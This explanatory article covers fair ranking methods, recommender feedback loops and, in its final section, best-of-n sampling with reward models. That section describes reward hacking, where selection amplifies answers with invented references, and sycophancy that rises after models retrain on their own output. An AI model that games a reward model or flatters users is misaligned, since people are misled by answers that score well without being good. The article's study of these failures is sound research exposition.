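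Sorting by relevance follows the probability ranking principle, which Stephen Robertson set out in 1977. Under this principle, the best list for users puts results in decreasing order of their probability of being relevant. A ranking's utility to employers is the sum of each applicant's relevance multiplied by their exposure, which is 2.581 for the sorted list. Swapping a less relevant applicant with a more relevant one ranked below them always raises this sum, so no order has a higher utility than the sorted one.

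But by the same arithmetic, some swaps barely lower the utility. Exchanging the third man and the first woman lowers it by the difference in relevance times the difference in attention, 0.01 × 0.07 = 0.0007. The woman's exposure rises by 0.07, or 16%. The principle leaves out that gain because it counts only the list's value to employers. Nobody objects to this when a library ranks books, because books don't benefit from being read.

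If the site instead put the six applicants in random order for each employer, everyone's expected exposure would be 0.55. The expected utility would be 2.561, 0.8% less than with the sorted list. On the steeper curve, the loss would be 2.1%. Even if employers looked only at the first name, the loss would be 3.1%, because the chance that this person suits the employer would fall from 80% to 77.5%.

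Random order loses so little utility only because the six scores are close. Singh and Joachims also consider a case where the three men have relevance 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80 and the three women have 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Employers would then lose 22% of the utility under a random order.

### From a fairness rule to a list

A site can usually do better than a completely random order. Singh and Joachims look for the stochastic policy that gives employers the highest expected utility while meeting a chosen fairness rule. Six applicants can be ranked in 720 orders and twenty in more than two quintillion, so assigning a probability to every order soon becomes impossible.

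Their method starts with a table that has one row per applicant and one column per position. The entry $P_{ij}$ is the probability that applicant i appears at position j. Each row adds up to 1, because every applicant has to appear somewhere, and each column adds up to 1, because every position holds one applicant. If $v_j$ is the attention at position j and $u_i$ is the applicant's relevance, then

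$$\text{exposure}_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\,v_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{utility} = \sum_i u_i \cdot \text{exposure}_i .$$

Both are weighted sums of the table's entries, so a standard technique called linear programming can find the table with the highest utility that satisfies a rule such as "the average man and the average woman get equal exposure". Without such a rule, it returns the sorted list.

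The site still has to show each employer an actual list, and filling each position separately could put the same person in two places. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem shows that any table of this kind is a weighted mix of ordinary rankings, with at most (N − 1)² + 1 rankings needed for N applicants. The site avoids duplicates by drawing one of those rankings with probability equal to its weight.

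Choosing between two lists by coin flip gives the men and women among the six applicants equal exposure. Both lists alternate between men and women, with each group in order of relevance, but one starts with a man and the other with a woman. Each group's average exposure is 0.55, and utility falls by 0.4%, to 2.570. Singh and Joachims report the same relative loss for a version with slightly higher relevances.

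Another rule would make exposure proportional to relevance, giving the women about 4% less exposure than the men instead of 45% less. That rule can be impossible to satisfy. If the women's average relevance were 0.02 and the men's were 0.81, the women would be due about 2.5% as much exposure as the men, but even in the last three of six positions they would get 55% as much.

Individuals can also get very different exposure when the group averages are equal. With the coin toss, the top man and the top woman each get an expected exposure of 0.82, while the third man gets 0.37, although he is only 0.02 less relevant than the top man. His exposure was 0.50 in the sorted list, so he loses some to close the gap between groups. Singh and Joachims acknowledge the problem and suggest treating each person as a group of one.

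In *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020) apply fairness to individual items. For a given search, all items of the same relevance grade should have the same expected exposure. A site can achieve this without making the results less relevant by shuffling only within grades, so that every item still ranks above those of a lower grade. Shuffling the whole collection would also equalize exposure, but the results would no longer be ordered by relevance. The hard part is deciding where to draw the line between grades. If all six applicants count as "suitable", they share exposure equally, but if the line falls between 0.78 and 0.77, the three men share the top positions, the three women share the bottom ones, and the 45% gap returns.

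### Adding noise to the scores

Solving a linear program for each search is practical for several hundred candidates but slow for more. The most common alternative is Plackett–Luce sampling, which Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank*. This method draws the first result from a softmax over all the scores, removes it, draws the second from a softmax over the remaining scores, and so on. A faster way to get exactly the same probabilities is to add a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, to each score and then sort once.

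How much this changes depends on the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, one of the women would come first in 43% of draws, compared with only 5% at 0.01. Plackett–Luce sampling does not by itself guarantee any particular division of exposure, so a site has to tune the temperature or, as Oosterhuis and colleagues do, train the scores so that the resulting exposure comes close to a target.

### Taking turns at the top

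A site that receives the same search many times can spread exposure without randomness by letting candidates take turns, as Biega and colleagues do. Their system keeps running totals of each candidate's attention and relevance, on a common scale. For each search, an optimizer looks for the order that will bring the totals closest together, so candidates who have received less attention than their relevance warrants tend to move up. The site can also set a minimum quality for every list.

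If employers looked only at the top result, the six applicants would come first 80, 79, 78, 77, 76 and 75 times over 465 searches. Past searches and the current scores alone determine the order, so no random draw is needed.

Biega and colleagues tested rotation on Airbnb listings from Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, using guests' ratings as the relevance scores. They repeated one search 20,000 times per city. When the order stayed fixed, the total mismatch between attention and relevance grew by the same amount with every search, but with rotation and no quality floor, it did not grow significantly. Many listings shared the top rating, so the first rotations did not lower the quality of the ranking. However, in artificial data where relevance fell exponentially and only the first position got attention, even a 50% quality floor prevented any rotation.

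Diaz and colleagues object to keeping a single tally of the attention owed to candidates across different searches. An accountant who is owed attention from searches for accountants might receive it in searches for payroll clerks, where it is less useful to both the accountant and the employer. A quality floor limits such mismatches but doesn't rule them out, so Diaz and colleagues measure exposure separately for each information need.

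### When nobody knows who is better

So far, the relevance scores have been exact. In *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021), Singh, Kempe and Joachims argue that uncertainty about the scores is a main cause of unfair rankings. They propose that if candidate A is at least as good as candidate B with a certain probability, a fair policy should treat A at least as well as B with at least that probability.

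Suppose two products have average ratings of 3.9 and 3.8 stars from ten reviews each. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one star and nothing else is known, the first product has about a 59% chance of being truly better. Always listing it first treats that chance as a certainty. With 1,000 reviews each, the chance would be about 99%, and a fixed order would be nearly fair.

This reason for spreading exposure differs from the one in the six-applicant example, and the two can conflict. If the site knew for certain that one applicant's relevance was 0.78 and another's 0.77, a proportional exposure rule would still give them almost equal attention. Singh and colleagues would always put the better one first, because they consider a ranking unfair only when someone with more merit gets worse treatment than someone with less.

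To follow their rule, a site can use Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible merit for each candidate from the probability distribution that the evidence supports and then sorts candidates by the drawn values. Each candidate then appears in the top ten, or the top k for any k, with exactly the probability that they belong there. A site can also promise candidates only a fraction of that probability, say 80%. It could use Thompson sampling for 80% of users and the usual sorted list for the rest, but using a linear program would keep the same promise with less loss to users.

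Singh and colleagues measured how much Thompson sampling lowers ranking quality on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. They ranked 40 films from one genre at a time, using only a tenth of the ratings so that the films' merits would be uncertain. Ranking quality fell by less than one percentage point, and by at most 2% in the most extreme variations they tried. They add that the industry would consider a 2% drop quite substantial.

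This approach depends on accurate probability distributions. If they underrate a group, Thompson sampling will rank its members too low on average. Singh and colleagues respond that every ranking contains such judgments, and that writing them down as probabilities at least lets other people examine them.

### A field test at a conference

The same researchers tried Thompson sampling on real users at KDD 2020, a data-mining conference held online. They built a service that ranked the conference papers for each participant, mostly by comparing the text of the papers with the participant's own publications. They randomly assigned the 923 people who signed up to either the ordinary sorted list or a randomized one. Half of them never used the service, which left 213 people with the sorted list and 248 with the randomized one.

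In the randomized version, the service added noise to each paper's score before sorting. Papers that scored low for everyone got more noise, because the researchers assumed that any paper reviewers had accepted must be highly relevant to somebody at the conference. This assumption is sensible for papers on unusual topics, whose wording matches few people's past work, but the researchers did not directly measure how uncertain the scores were.

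The service displayed five papers per page, and a paper counted as seen when a user reached its page. Randomizing roughly halved the number of papers in the lowest tier of exposure. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when everyone has the same amount, fell from 0.330 to 0.300.

| Average per user | Sorted list | Randomized list |
|---|---|---|
| Pages viewed | 10.81 | 10.80 |
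| Abstracts read | 3.72 | 2.68 |
| Papers added to calendar | 1.44 | 0.85 |
| PDFs opened | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Bookmarks added | 0.32 | 0.61 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but the test was too small to establish Singh and colleagues' conclusion that fairness did not appear to hurt users much. People with the randomized list read 28% fewer abstracts and added 41% fewer papers to their calendars, differences that would matter a great deal if they were real. Both groups viewed the same number of pages, which is better evidence that people stayed patient than that they found what they wanted.

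### When one group's scores say less

Scores can be right on average for every group and still be much more informative about one group than another. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (Rastogi and Joachims, 2024) gives the example of a college with 500 places and 12,000 applicants. A model ranks the applications, and staff then review them from the top to see who is qualified. The model has plenty of data on the 10,000 applicants from the majority group, so it gives 1,000 of them a 90% chance of being qualified and the other 9,000 a 1% chance. It has little data on the 2,000 minority applicants and gives each a 10% chance.

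About 200 minority applicants are qualified. But the college fills all its places from the 1,000 majority applicants at the top of the list, so it never reviews any minority applications.

Thompson sampling helps less here than one might expect because it ignores which group each applicant belongs to. Rastogi and Joachims propose Equal-Opportunity Ranking, which tries to have found the same fraction of each group's qualified applicants by every point in the list. It sorts each group separately, then merges the two lists by always taking the next person from whichever group keeps the fractions closest to equal. Because it involves no random draw, it can offer a guarantee about a single list that will never be repeated. The table shows what each method would find, on average, in the college's first 500 reviews.

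| Order of review | Qualified majority applicants found | Qualified minority applicants found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by probability | 450 (45%) | 0 (0%) | 450 |
| Thompson sampling | 341 (34%) | 8 (4%) | 349 |
| Equal-Opportunity Ranking | 160 (16%) | 32 (16%) | 192 |
| Completely random | 41 (4%) | 8 (4%) | 50 |

In this example, equal treatment more than doubles the number of applications the college has to review. To fill all 500 places, it would have to review about 1,300 applications with Equal-Opportunity Ranking, compared with about 560 with the sorted list. The effect is much smaller in Rastogi and Joachims's other example, a search for four patients for a medical trial. The top four people include 3.0 eligible patients on average with Equal-Opportunity Ranking, compared with 3.3 when sorted by probability. How much efficiency a site or college loses depends on how much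 less informative the model's predictions are for one of the groups.

The method assumes that the probabilities are accurate within each group and that human reviewers make no mistakes. It sends more applicants from the poorly understood group to human review, and those reviews can be used to train a better model. As the scores become more informative, less is lost by following the rule.

### Averages and single lists

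A policy can be fair on average even though every list it produces is lopsided. When a coin toss picks one of the two alternating lists, whichever sex comes second in that list gets 25% less exposure. This evens out over hundreds of employers, but an applicant whom only one employer ever looks up doesn't benefit from the averaging.

Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026), in *Scoring Is Not Enough*, therefore measure unfairness in each list before taking the average. By this standard, tossing a coin between the two alternating lists is no fairer than always showing one of them. A single fixed list with one man first, then the three women, then the other two men does better than both. The women get only 10% less exposure than the men, and employers lose 0.35% of the utility.

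Finding such a list requires considering all the candidates together. The usual practice is to score each candidate separately and sort, perhaps with a bonus for one group, but the right bonus depends on who else is in the search. The paper proves this with a pool in which all members of a group are identical, so a fixed scoring rule must rank everyone from one group above everyone from the other. Whichever group it favors, the opposite order is better for some mixes of candidates. Randomizing the scores doesn't remove the problem. In a small simulation, Plackett–Luce sampling gave almost the same trade-offs between utility and fairness as the best fixed scores, and both fell clearly short of the best possible lists.

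Building the list one position at a time, while checking the effect on both goals, came closer. Keeping four partly built lists at once came closer still, especially when fairness had a large weight. These results hold for fairness within each list. If a site runs the same search thousands of times and only the average matters, the linear program's mix of rankings is already the best possible.

### Burying the best result

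The main objection to random order is that it can hurt users. Someone who searches for their bank by name wants one particular page, and any reshuffling that moves it down makes the search worse. Even if the average loss is small, a few users may lose a lot while most lose nothing.

Ganguly (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Risk Analysis of Stochastic Rankers*, asks how much a reshuffle can change the quality of a single list. The change depends on where the relevant results started and how far the policy may move them. Suppose only one result in a list of ten is useful, and the list's quality is 1 divided by that result's position. If the result starts in first place and moves to another position at random, quality falls from 1 to 0.21 on average. If it starts in fifth place, quality rises from 0.20 to 0.30 on average, because moving to first place raises quality more than moving to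 last place lowers it. Randomizing therefore lowers quality most when the original ranking was already right.

Limiting the moves to a few positions greatly reduces the danger, which in Ganguly's analysis then no longer grows with the length of the list. He tested a formula for predicting the size of the change, using three systems from a 2022 fair-ranking competition. For each system, he used ten lists per search to estimate how far it tended to move results. The predictions were high enough for most small changes but often too low for the largest ones, which occurred when a relevant result near the top moved a long way. A site that relied on the formula would therefore often underestimate the changes that hurt users most.

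Several of the methods already described limit this damage. Shuffling only within a relevance grade keeps the bank's page on top, provided the system has graded it as the one good answer. A quality floor, like that of Biega and colleagues, rules out any order that loses too much ranking quality. *Inference-time Stochastic Ranking with Risk Control* (2023) adds a statistical guarantee. It randomizes the rankings of an existing scoring model while keeping the loss of utility below a chosen limit with high probability. Candidates get no matching guarantee of fair exposure, because exposure becomes only as fair as that limit allows.

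Singh and Joachims also recommend tying the random draw to the user's identity, so that someone who repeats a search sees the same order and can find a result again. Different users still see different orders, which is enough to spread exposure.

Even a small loss can fall mainly on one group of users. *Hidden Disparities in Ranking* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) considers a job site that ranks managerial jobs better for men and administrative jobs better for women. The two gaps cancel out, so the site serves men and women equally well on average. The paper proposes checking quality for each group within each job category and also setting a target level of quality, because a site could otherwise make the groups equal by serving both badly.

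A fixed order can also put the best result far down the list. In the six-applicant example, 20% of employers would find the top-ranked applicant unsuitable, and all of them would have to look further down the sorted list.

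## Recommendation feeds: when an early lead feeds on itself

In the hiring examples, an applicant's score stayed the same no matter how many employers saw it. On a music or video site, scores usually come from users' past behavior, so an item's current position affects its later score. The system shows only the k items with the highest scores, so only those items can get clicks, which raise their scores in the next update. Items below the cutoff get no clicks, even if people would have liked them.

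In a recommendation feed, real people supply every click, but the system decides what they can click on. This differs from training a model on its own labels, where the errors come from the model.

### Two equally good songs

Suppose an app has two songs, A and B, and each gets a click from one in ten of the listeners who are shown it. The app scores each song by its total clicks. Both songs start with one click, and then an early listener happens to click on A, putting it ahead 2 to 1. The app then shows one song to each of 100 listeners per round and updates the scores after every round. The table gives the average number of clicks for A and B under three rules.

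| Rule | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | A's share of clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always show the leader (argmax) | 2 and 1 | 12 and 1 | 22 and 1 | 52 and 1 | 98% |
| Draw in proportion to clicks | 2 and 1 | 8.7 and 4.3 | 15.3 and 7.7 | 35.3 and 17.7 | 67% |
| Show each song to half the listeners | 2 and 1 | 7 and 6 | 12 and 11 | 27 and 26 | 51% |

All three rules bring in 50 new clicks on average, so the app's owner would see no problem in the totals. Only the band that recorded B is worse off under argmax.

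Showing items in proportion to their clicks does not undo A's lucky click. A gets two thirds of the showings and therefore two thirds of the new clicks, so on average its lead stays at 2 to 1. Individual runs vary widely. If the app updates the scores after every click, B ends up ahead in a quarter of them.

Softmax does worse because it responds to the gap in clicks, which keeps growing. At a temperature of 1, A's one-click lead gives it 73% of the first round. A then typically leads by five or six clicks and gets more than 99% of the second round. A higher temperature only delays this. *Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)* (2018) finds a similar threshold for websites ranked by popularity. If users favor higher positions strongly enough, the ratio between two otherwise identical sites' chances of being clicked grows as more people search.

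Scoring songs by clicks per showing corrects overestimates but can leave underestimates in place, because the app collects new evidence only about the songs it shows. If A got 2 clicks from its first 10 showings, further showings will pull its rate down from 20% toward the true 10%. But a song with a true rate of 10% has a 35% chance of getting no clicks in its first 10 showings. Its score is then zero, and argmax never shows it again as long as the other song has at least one click.

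### Eight histories of the same music market

A real market runs only once, so nobody can check whether a hit would have succeeded a second time. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports an experiment that avoided this problem by running several copies of one market. The experiment's website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of whom came from a website popular with teenagers. Visitors could listen to, rate and download any song.

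A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the rest among eight "worlds", where people could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads. The researchers ran two experiments, each with about 700 people per world. In the first, everyone saw the songs in a grid in random order. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw them in a single column, with the most downloaded at the top.

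In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among the people who chose independently. The hits also differed from world to world. Some difference would arise by chance, so Salganik and colleagues repeatedly split the independent group into random halves and measured how much a song's share of downloads differed between the halves. Shares differed more between worlds than between these halves. Both the inequality and the differences between worlds were greater in the second experiment than in the first.

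Quality still mattered, if quality means a song's popularity among people who chose independently. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs' market shares varied the most, because a good song could become either a modest success or a runaway hit.

Social influence drove these results, and no recommendation algorithm was involved. The first experiment listed songs in random order, which gave no song a better position, so the extra inequality came entirely from people reacting to the download counts. The second is harder to interpret because its sorted column made the counts more prominent and also gave popular songs better positions, and the design can't separate the two effects. Women made up 36% of participants in the first experiment and 74% in the second, though the researchers doubt that this difference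 mattered much.

Inequality was fairly stable by the end of each experiment. Listeners could still choose any of the 48 songs, whereas under argmax the two-song app never offers B again.

A follow-up experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, reversed the songs' apparent popularity partway through an online music market with 12,207 participants in total. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

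Better scores can make such a market more predictable without making it more equal. In simulations based on Music Lab, *Measuring and Optimizing Cultural Markets* (2014) found that sorting songs by downloads made success much less predictable, while ranking them by expected performance added almost no unpredictability in one of two settings. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) proves that if a site always ranks songs by true quality and buyers influence one another, the best song almost surely ends up with the entire market, even if it is only slightly better than the others.

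### Simulated shoppers

Platforms rarely let outsiders run long experiments, so most research on recommenders' long-term effects uses simulations. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) simulated 24 months of shopping, starting from the purchase records of 2,191 Amazon customers across 1,561 product categories. Each customer had a list of 20 recommended items, and the recommender retrained every month on the latest purchases. For each purchase, customers followed the list with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate. Otherwise they chose from a mixture of bestsellers, their usual purchases and a few unfamiliar items.

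The researchers compared customers who always followed the recommendations with customers who never did. With every recommender, following the list spread each person's purchases more evenly, lowering the average individual Gini coefficient by 11% to 35%. But with most recommenders, it made purchases across the whole market more concentrated, by up to 28%. Both effects can happen together. If ten people each buy only one product, and each chooses a different product, ten products sell. If all ten switch to the same five bestsellers, each person's purchases are more varied, but only five products sell.

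The most extreme recommender, LightGCN, filled its lists entirely with the 20 most popular items. When the simulated customers always followed its recommendations, every other item stopped selling. Customers drew at random from their lists, with higher-scoring items more likely, but they could not draw items that the top-k rule had excluded.

The main exception was NeuMF, which was also the most accurate recommender in the comparison. With full adoption, overall demand was about as concentrated as with none. NeuMF also made customers' purchases up to 33% less alike, while LightGCN made them more than twice as alike. Item-KNN, an older method that recommends items often bought by the same people, made purchases slightly less alike but still concentrated overall demand.

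The team's follow-up, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), tested eight recommenders and added listening records from the music service Last.fm. On the Amazon data, full adoption of the SpectralCF recommender raised the market's Gini coefficient from 0.71 to 0.95. Item-KNN was the exception this time, moving some purchases toward mid-ranked and niche products. On Last.fm, overall concentration changed little under any recommender, and Item-KNN left it lower than the others did.

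The follow-up also casts doubt on the finding that individuals explore more. The individual Gini coefficient measures how evenly people spread their purchases among the items they have bought, so it can fall without anyone trying anything new. With SpectralCF on Last.fm, users mostly divided their listening more evenly among artists they already played. Over the 24 months, individual variety shrank under every recommender and at every adoption rate, including zero, so some of the narrowing must come from the simulated users' own habits.

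The customer habits in these simulations are assumptions. For example, bestsellers make up 40% of the items a customer considers when ignoring the recommendations. The simulations also leave out prices and brand loyalty, so the results are better evidence that recommenders differ from one another than of how concentrated a real market will become.

### What exploration costs on live platforms

A platform can break the loop through exploration, which means sometimes showing items whose appeal is uncertain in order to learn about them. This makes the feed somewhat worse at first, because some of those items turn out to be worse than what they replaced.

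*PIE* (Mahajan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) separated this drawback from the benefit in a four-week test on Facebook Watch, a video service. The system used Thompson sampling to choose creators who were new to a user, and exploratory videos made up about 6% of what the user saw. The test also used two versions of the ordinary recommender, one trained with data from exploration and one without. The table compares three groups with users who got neither the exploratory videos nor the recommender trained with that data. A "strong connection" means that a user repeatedly engaged with the same creator within a set period.

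| What users got | Engagement | Strong connections with creators |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory videos only | −0.53% | +0.55% |
| Recommender trained on exploration data only | +0.28% | No significant change |
| Both | No significant change | +3.50% |

The better recommender recovered about half of the lost engagement, and the remaining difference was too small to detect. Users who never saw an exploratory video also benefited from the data, so a platform could limit these videos, and the resulting loss of engagement, to a small group of users and still benefit everyone.

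Measuring the benefit to new items is harder. If exploration helps a video catch on, users in the comparison group will see it too. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, therefore divided the videos as well as the users on a large short-video platform. One group of users saw only the first set of videos, ranked as usual. Another saw only the second set, with some positions reserved for new or little-watched videos. Once a video had received a certain number of positive reactions, it was no longer eligible for those positions, and the researchers counted only what happened afterwards.

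With exploration, 119% more videos passed 100 positive reactions within a week. Over three months, the number that passed 10,000, 1 million and 10 million rose by 48%, 51% and 54% respectively. The similar gains at these three levels suggest that the ordinary system had been missing future hits as well as minor successes.

Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalog from some users for four weeks to test whether users benefit from a larger choice of videos. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. This evidence is indirect, since losing familiar videos may bother people more than never discovering new ones. But they also ran a six-week test in which Thompson sampling added randomness to the ranking scores in proportion to their uncertainty. Positive reactions to new videos rose by 1% to 3%, and the number of satisfied users also rose. Exploration that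 targets uncertain items may therefore do no visible harm in the short term.

Exploration doesn't have to be random. Pinterest, an image-sharing site, adds a bonus to an item's score that shrinks as more people see it, as Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *PinEqualizer*. The bonus is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{1+\beta n}},$$

where n is the number of times users have seen the item, α sets the size of the bonus and β sets how fast it shrinks. If β is 0.01, the bonus is half its original size after 300 views and a tenth after 9,900. The site can still rank by the highest total, but an item with few views gets a chance to show whether its low score was right.

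Between 2024 and 2025, the number of new items on Pinterest that gathered enough engagement within 28 days for reliable prediction rose by 41%. The number of providers with more than a set share of the site's engagement rose by 99%. Because these figures compare one year with the next, other changes at Pinterest may have contributed. Pinterest also ran a long experiment that withheld new content from some users, and found that the later gains in retention from showing new content outweighed the short-term losses.

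Much of Pinterest's progress came from more accurate scores. Its ranking models had relied heavily on past engagement, which new items lack, so engineers hid that information at random during training to make the models use the content. This and other improvements to the models' inputs raised engagement with under-explored items by 18.5% in the feed of related images. The bonus added 3.1%, and a more elaborate version added a further 5.3%.

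Exploration can also lead a recommender to learn something its operators didn't intend. Luo and Yao (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on a short-video platform to weaken habitual viewing. The promoted videos turned out very popular, the recommender learned this, and late-night use rose by 14.75%. The effect lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

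### User choice, supply and the algorithm

Concentrated demand doesn't prove that a recommender caused it. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of viewing choices, built from the records of two million Netflix users, to predict what would happen under other recommenders. Random recommendations would cut engagement by 16% but barely make viewing more diverse. Recommending the most popular titles to everyone would cut engagement by 12% and make viewing much less diverse.

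People who receive a recommendation for a title are more likely to watch it than average users who don't. In the model, about 51% of this difference comes from their already being more interested, 42% from Netflix choosing people on whom a recommendation has an especially large effect, and only 7% from the effect that exposure would have on anyone. Exposure still triples an average user's chance of watching a title, but that chance starts out very low.

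This is strong evidence that users' tastes matter, but those tastes may partly reflect years of earlier recommendations. Switching to random recommendations would not erase the fame a series had already gained from a prominent place on the home page.

An experiment on Netflix subscribers suggests that poor predictions are one source of concentration. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) followed 8.5 million subscribers for 60 days. One group kept an unchanged recommender while the other received every improvement that engineers released. The improvements reduced concentration by 5.7% in recommendations and 1.2% in viewing, measured by the sum of the titles' squared shares. Total viewing time rose by 0.37%.

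Aridor and colleagues explain that a recommender tends to fall back on hits when it has too little data to match a viewer with something less popular. Better models need less data, so they can recommend more moderately popular titles. The least popular half of the catalog gained almost nothing. Viewing changed only about a fifth as much as the recommendations did, which suggests that users' choices dampen the recommendations' effect. Netflix employed or paid everyone who worked on the two studies. A less mature recommender might also behave differently.

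The supply of new material matters too. In *The Price of Isolation* (2026), a platform gave some viewers access to new posts from only 10% of creators, while a comparison group could see new posts from 70%. Viewers with the smaller supply finished 19% fewer new posts and slightly more established ones. A platform with few new creators could therefore have concentrated viewing even if its ranking were fair to newcomers.

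But the supply depends partly on what the system showed earlier. In the short-video experiment, the exploration group's lead in the number of successful videos grew over time, because its creators went on to make more of them.

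## Keeping the best of n answers from a language model

In best-of-n sampling, a system draws n answers from a language model (64, for example), scores each with a reward model, and shows the user only the highest-scoring one. Unlike a recommender, which can rank only the items in its catalog, a language model can write as many answers to a question as its operator will pay for. When n is large, picking the top score selects an answer from far into the upper tail of the score distribution.

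### Where the scores come from

A reward model learns from comparisons. People see two answers to the same question and choose the better one, and training adjusts the model's scores until they predict these choices. As Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain, the standard method uses the Bradley–Terry formula. If the answers score $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that people choose A is

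$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

With a lead of 0.1, the predicted chance that people would choose A is therefore only 52.5%, but best-of-n returns A every time, however small its lead.

When people choose between answers, they weigh truthfulness, tone, safety and much else. Training reduces all of this to one score, a step Wang and colleagues describe as lossy compression. Traits that often go with good answers, such as length or a confident tone, can raise the score even when they don't make a particular answer better.

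### How a rare flaw becomes common

Suppose 1% of a model's answers cite an invented reference, and the reward model scores all of these above every other answer. Best-of-n then returns an answer with an invented reference whenever at least one of the n answers contains one, which happens with probability $1-0.99^n$.

| Answers drawn | Chance that the chosen answer has the flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
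| 16 | 15% |
| 64 | 47% |
| 256 | 92% |

Every row uses the same language model. Someone who audited its answers one at a time would find the flaw in one answer out of a hundred and might reasonably call it rare.

Best-of-n increases the flaw's frequency less if the reward model only tends to overrate it. Suppose the flawed answers all score in the top tenth, where they are spread evenly and make up one in ten answers. Best-of-n then returns a flawed answer 8% of the time with 16 answers and 10% with 64. The rate never exceeds 10%, because even if the winner always comes from the top tenth, only one in ten answers there is flawed.

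Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, prove a general rule for how best-of-n changes the rate of misaligned answers, meaning answers that show some unwanted behavior. The rule depends on what share of the answers to a given prompt are misaligned at each score. If that share never falls as the score rises, best-of-n returns misaligned answers at least as often as the model does on its own, and increasing n never lowers the rate. If the share never rises with the score, selection never raises the rate. This follows because drawing more answers either raises the highest score or leaves it unchanged, and the chance that the selected answer is misaligned is the share at its score, averaged over the scores it might have. The theorem does not cover cases where the share rises over some scores and falls over others.

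Before deploying best-of-n, a developer can score a sample of single answers, label the misaligned ones and plot the share of misaligned answers against the score. If the line is flat, selection should have little effect on how often the chosen answer is misaligned.

Africa and Mani's experiments show why the test is useful. They planted faults in 108 language models and then retrained the models on their own output, for instance on whichever of three answers a model was most confident about. This generally reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a scoring system) but increased sycophancy (agreeing with users' mistakes). Most of the change appeared even where the score had little connection to misalignment, so they attribute it mainly to training on the models' own output rather than to the selection. Choosing the best of three is also weak selection, since it can at most triple the rate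 of any kind of answer.

### How far best-of-n moves a model

To calculate the KL divergence between best-of-n and the base distribution, replace each answer's score with its percentile u, the fraction of the model's answers that score lower. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of n answers falls below u only if all n do, which has probability $u^n$, so its probability density is $n u^{n-1}$. The base density is 1 everywhere, which gives

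$$\text{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

because $\ln u$ averages $-1/n$ for the highest of n draws. The result is 1.84 for n = 16, 3.17 for n = 64 and 5.91 for n = 1,000.

The formula is exact if two answers can never tie or repeat. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that in general it is only an upper bound, though many papers treated it as exact for all models. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. At most, selection returns the better one every time, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

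They also show that the formula is too high by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely answer. If no answer has more than a one-in-a-million chance, the error at n = 64 is at most about 0.008. The formula is therefore much more reliable for long essays, which almost never repeat word for word, than for one-word answers.

The density $n u^{n-1}$ is never greater than n, so best-of-n can't make any answer more than n times as likely as before. At n = 16, the invented references rise from 1% to 15%, close to the limit of 16%.

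The benefit of selection levels off much sooner than this limit does. The chosen answer's average percentile is n/(n + 1), so with a perfect reward model it would beat a fresh random answer 94% of the time at n = 16 and 98% at n = 64. Going from 16 to 64 answers adds 4 percentage points to the win rate but triples the frequency of the invented references.

### True quality rises, then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements. Paying people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so the OpenAI researchers treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the truth in place of human judgment. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then used a proxy to pick the best of n answers and checked the gold scores of the answers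 it picked.

As n grew, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score closely followed

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d=\sqrt{\text{KL}},$$

where α captures the early gain and β the later loss. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. They chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it at n = 60,000, where the KL divergence is about 10.

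Larger proxies and more training data both gave better results. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the amount of data affects results. Such a law would help a developer decide how many labels to buy. A larger language model writing the answers gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with, but its results peaked and began to fall at almost the same KL divergence.

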